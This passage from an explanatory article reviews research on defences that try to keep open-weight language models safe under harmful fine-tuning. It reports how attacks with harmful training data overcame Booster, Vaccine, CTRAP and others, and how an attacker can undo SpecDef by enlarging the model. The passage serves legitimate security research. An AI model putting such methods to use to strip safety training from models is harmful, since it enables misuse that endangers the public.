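Rosati and colleagues stopped each run as soon as the attack succeeded, whereas Zloczower and colleagues kept training to see whether any defence would hold. They tested Booster, CTRAP, SDD, Vaccine and two other methods that train a model to stay safe under small disturbances (VAA and SAM-unlearning). They applied each to four models with seven or eight billion weights, then trained adapters for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. A judge model scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

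In all 72 runs, the model ended with a higher harmfulness score than it had at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so the defences often didn't delay the rise much.

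"More harmful than at release" is a low bar, however, and VAA on the Zephyr model barely cleared it, never scoring above 0.069. The defence also greatly reduced the model's general ability. Before the attack, the defended model averaged 42.5% on four tests of general ability, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr. VAA therefore gave Zephyr resistance without stability, and a longer attack might have broken this defence too.

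Harmful training sometimes damaged the model, which is what a trap is meant to do. Qwen3 defended with VAA fell from 45.5% to 25.5% on the general tests, which is close to guessing. But CTRAP, which was designed as a trap, worked much less well on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. When Llama 2 was defended with Vaccine, the attack improved general ability from 45.1% to 53.7%, presumably by undoing damage from the defence.

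Zloczower and colleagues didn't test TAR, RepNoise, SEAM or LoX, and they ran each combination only once, but their explanation for the failures also applies to those methods. A developer can train a model to withstand small changes to its weights, or a simulated attack of a certain length, but an attacker can always change the weights more or train for longer. Simulating a longer attack doesn't solve this, because the attacker chooses the length of the real attack after seeing the released model.

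### Raising the curvature

SpecDef, the defence that Rosati and colleagues built from their theory, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model computes the same function as before but becomes extremely sensitive to changes in its weights. SpecDef doesn't simulate an attacker.

Rescaling a model's weights can make it harder to fine-tune without changing its output. Suppose a model has two weights, c and w, and its output is c × w × x, where x is the input. The output is x when c = 1 and w = 1, and also when c = 0.0001 and w = 10,000. But if training changes c by 0.001, the output changes by 0.001x in the first version and by 10x in the second. A learning rate that works well in the first version would wreck the second, and one small enough to be safe for c may be too small to teach the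 model anything.

SpecDef does very well on stability. When Rosati and colleagues changed 25 singular values in each of five layers, scores on standard tests moved by at most one point, even when α was a billion. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, took less than 15 seconds.

SpecDef also stopped the attacks in the paper's standard tests. When the biology training was repeated on the ELM version of Llama with SpecDef applied at α = 10,000, the model collapsed within about 10 steps at every learning rate, and its score stayed near or below the level of guessing. A model has collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. The paper counts this as a success for the defence because the attacker is left with a broken model. Protecting refusals took a larger factor. With α = 10,000, only some runs collapsed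 at most learning rates, while with α = 1,000,000 all did. Three training algorithms designed to cope with curvature also failed to get around SpecDef at high strengths.

Weak settings can backfire, because a moderate increase in sensitivity makes training faster. SpecDef also fails the trainability condition completely, because it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues hope that a later version could target particular kinds of data. For now, any company that wants to adapt the model to its own documents would have a reason to remove the defence.

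### What it costs to undo

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own approach. An attacker who knows that someone has inflated the singular values can restore fast training by making the model larger, without changing what it computes. If the largest singular value is M, a model about k times as large can bring it down to

M^(1/k)

If the defender raises a singular value from 1 to 10,000, the attacker can reduce it to 10,000^(1/4) = 10 by making the model four times as large. Reducing it to 10 from a million takes a model six times as large, and from a billion, nine times. Each time the defender multiplies the singular value by another ten, the attacker only has to enlarge the model by one more multiple of its original size.

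They tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. Undoing a factor of 100,000 required a model about four times as large, and undoing a factor of 10 million required one about ten times as large. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. For a model with eight billion weights, a fourfold increase in size would raise the memory needed for full fine-tuning from 128 to 512 gigabytes by the earlier count, and the number of accelerators from two to seven. That would prevent many people working at home from fine-tuning the model, but not a well-funded group.

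The theorem covers fewer defences than the paper's main text claims. Rosati and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions about the network and its inputs, only large weight matrices can produce unlimited curvature. The theorem therefore applies to SpecDef and to any other method that slows training by enlarging those matrices, but the main text extends the conclusion to every method that tries to make harmful training slow. In the earlier defences they examined, including TAR and RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues found singular values close to those of the undefended model. These methods don't raise the curvature in this way, and Rosati and colleagues accept in the appendix that the theory doesn't rule them out as a class.

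The earlier defences seem to do nearly the opposite, leaving the harmful loss almost flat in the directions that matter, so short steps make little progress. This would explain why several of them worked at the lowest learning rate but failed at a higher one. It would also make them easier to defeat than SpecDef, and Rosati and colleagues defeated most of them with an attack based on this idea. The evidence against these methods is therefore experimental, and a better method of the same general type remains possible in principle.

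Rosati and colleagues suggest seeking guarantees against determined attackers from methods that don't depend on the speed of training, such as encryption or hardware that checks which model it is running. Both would restrict what people can do with the weights, making the release less open than today's. Even a model that completely resisted fine-tuning could still be attacked with methods that need no training, such as jailbreak prompts.
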